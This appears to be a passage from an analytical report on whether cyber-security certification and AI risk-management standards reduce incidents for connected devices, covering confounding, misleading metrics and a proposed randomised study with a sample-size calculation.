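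A certificate that has no effect could produce the same gap if careful organisations are more likely to hold one. Suppose careful organisations make two claims a year per 1,000 and careless ones make 20, whether or not they are certified. If 95% of certified organisations are careful but only 30% of the others are, the certified group makes 2.9 claims per 1,000, which is 80% fewer than the 14.6 made by the others.

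This could explain the whole gap only if carelessness greatly increased claims, by a factor of ten in the example. Such and colleagues also give a good reason to expect the controls to work. Some of the 80% is therefore probably a real effect, but the claims data cannot show how much.

Researchers could remove much of the self-selection by studying organisations that had to get certified. In DSIT's survey, 35% of certificate holders gave government contracts as their main reason for first getting certified. Researchers could compare these organisations' claims before and after certification with those of similar firms without such contracts.

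NCSC describes a large wealth management firm that tried something close to this. The firm asked its network of more than 2,800 independent businesses to get Cyber Essentials Plus, and then saw around 80% fewer security incidents. The businesses did not volunteer, so self-selection is less likely to explain the fall. But the published summary has no comparison group, so a year with fewer attacks or another security measure could explain part of it.

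Customers find it hard to tell whether the scheme reduces incidents. Among organisations that used it to manage their suppliers' risks, 8% had noticed fewer incidents, 35% had not, and 57% found it too difficult to say.

According to *Mind the security gap*, attackers have compromised well-known British organisations that held a certificate at the time. These cases show that certification does not prevent every attack, but they are weak evidence that the scheme does not work, because even if only one certified organisation in 1,000 suffered a serious attack each year, there would still be 31 cases annually.

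The results for Cyber Essentials also transfer poorly to the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 23894. The scheme specifies five controls that an assessor can check, while the two AI documents describe how to choose controls. Cyber Essentials also protects an organisation's own computers, whereas a device maker has to protect products in other people's buildings. The findings are good evidence for installing updates promptly but much weaker evidence for running a risk process.

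### When better work produces worse numbers

Better monitoring of a deployed product can make it look less reliable. Suppose the pump monitors miss 20 faults a year, but the manufacturer hears about only five of them. It then improves the model and starts checking the utilities' repair records. The monitors now miss 12 faults a year, and the manufacturer learns of 11. The number of missed faults reported to the manufacturer has more than doubled, even though the actual number has fallen by 40%.

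Attackers can distort a comparison in the other direction by switching targets. Suppose two groups of makers each suffer 50 attacks a year, and the first group improves its security. The first group might then suffer 20 attacks and the second 80. A researcher who compared the two groups would find 75% fewer attacks in the first, although the total is still 100. The improvement helped the first group but did not make connected devices safer overall.

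A manufacturer also rarely changes one thing at a time. The pump monitor's manufacturer might adopt the AI RMF in the same year that it prepares for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, moves its signing key into secure hardware and fits interlocks at a customer's request. If incidents then fall, any of the four changes could be the reason. Even without such overlaps, a before-and-after comparison is risky. Radanliev and colleagues warn that growing digital use changes the risks and makes past records a poor guide.

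The choice of what to count also matters. In the fifth wave of the UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey*, 82% of businesses reported some kind of cyber incident, so whether a business has had any incident is a poor way to distinguish good security from bad. The survey follows the same organisations over time, and 54% reported the same experience of incidents at each point. A fair comparison therefore has to account for each organisation's history.

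Other measures that people suggest for AI-enabled devices have traps of their own:

| Measure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|
| Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices | A maker that watches its devices closely may find more reasons to recall them |
| Published policies for reporting security flaws | UK law now requires consumer device makers to offer a way to report flaws, so an increase may show obedience to the law and not faster repairs |
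| Injury rates at firms with certified safety-management systems | Firms with few injuries may find it easier to get certified |
| Attacks blocked after threat modelling (a structured search for ways an attacker could cause harm) | The count rises with the number of attacks as well as with the quality of the defence |

Each measure is more useful when paired with a second one. For example, a maker could report recalls together with the time between the first complaint and the recall. A rise in recalls would suggest better monitoring if that time got shorter, but worse products if it got longer.

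### Does the process prevent failures or produce paperwork?

The best argument for process standards is that firms need a process to apply security controls consistently. In the Cyber Essentials research, the controls mitigate most vulnerabilities if a firm applies them almost perfectly, and this condition is the research's main weakness. To meet it, somebody has to know which devices are in service, notice that a fix is available, have the authority to release it and check that it has arrived. Without a process for this, the controls protect only the devices that somebody remembers. The AI RMF and ISO/IEC 23894 are largely about setting up such a process.

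A risk process can also uncover problems that no list of controls covers. For example, the pump monitor's team found this way that its model had learned to treat bearing wear as normal.

In DSIT's survey, 85% of UK certificate holders believed that Cyber Essentials had improved their understanding of security risks, and some interviewees said it had revealed weaknesses they had not known about. But organisations that had never held a certificate were similarly confident in their understanding. The evaluators suspect overconfidence, so self-reported improvement is poor evidence of whether the scheme helped.

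DSIT's evaluators surveyed 53 organisations that were certified to ISO 27001, the best-known standard for managing information security, but did not hold Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42% said they met only some of the five basic controls. The sample is small, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and some organisations may have had good reasons to leave a control out. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a management process will produce sound devices without further checks.

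Sceptics go further and argue that process standards mainly produce documents. If customers stop asking questions when they see the word "aligned", the maker loses a reason to fix the product. Engineers who fill in the tables also have less time for testing. Small makers suffer most, and Such and colleagues cite research in which medium-sized firms could not meet many ISO 27001 requirements.

*The Relative Effectiveness of widely used Risk Controls*, a study from Oxford, lends some support to this view. It concludes that nobody can measure the value of complying with risk-control standards scientifically or verifiably. Compliance may still have a benefit, so the finding counts against both suppliers that advertise a precise benefit and critics who are certain there is none.

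In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose a stricter alternative, in which developers of high-risk AI must prove that their risks are below thresholds set by a regulator. They point to nuclear power, where a reactor's designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. They argue that partly addressing some risks does not show that the remaining risk is acceptable. By that standard, a completed mapping with no thresholds would not show it either.

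They wrote about advanced AI that could threaten whole societies, but their idea also works well for parts of a connected device. A regulator could require no more than one false stop per pump every ten years, and the manufacturer could test for it. The idea is less suited to attacks. If a manufacturer had to keep the yearly chance of a stolen signing key below one in 100,000, it could respond only with a calculation full of guesses, so the requirement would just produce more paperwork.

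The sceptics are probably right about process work that ends in a policy, but work that leads to a test or a change to the device probably can make it more secure or reliable. For example, a fixed vibration limit on the pump monitor catches slow wear regardless of why the manufacturer added it. It is still unknown how often manufacturers that follow the two documents make such changes.

### A study that could be done

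Mumtaz and colleagues could not run a controlled experiment, but an insurer or a group of water utilities could. It might recruit device makers that do not yet follow the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 23894 and randomly choose which start this year and which start next year. Choosing randomly would prevent the more careful makers from all starting first, and every maker would eventually get the same help.

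The researchers would need to define "following" in advance, for example as a set number of completed tests with thresholds. They should take the results from the utilities' repair records, because a maker's own reports become more complete as its monitoring improves.

The number of devices they need depends on how rare the failure is. If r₁ and r₂ are the yearly failure rates in the two groups, a study that has an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, needs roughly this many device-years in each group:

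7.85 × (r₁ + r₂) ÷ (r₁ − r₂)²

Suppose the work halves false stops, from 0.1 to 0.05 per pump per year. If every pump gave independent evidence, each group would need about 470 pump-years. But pumps from one maker share a model, so the study needs several makers. If each maker has 500 pumps in the study for a year, and the makers' rates typically differ from the average by about half, 12 makers in each group should be enough.

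A study of 24 makers is realistic and could show whether the work makes devices more reliable, but it would show almost nothing about the worst security risk, which is a maker losing its signing key. If each maker has a 1% chance of this per year, the 24 makers together would have about one loss every four years. Detecting a halving of that risk would require about 4,700 maker-years in each group, or 470 makers followed for ten years.
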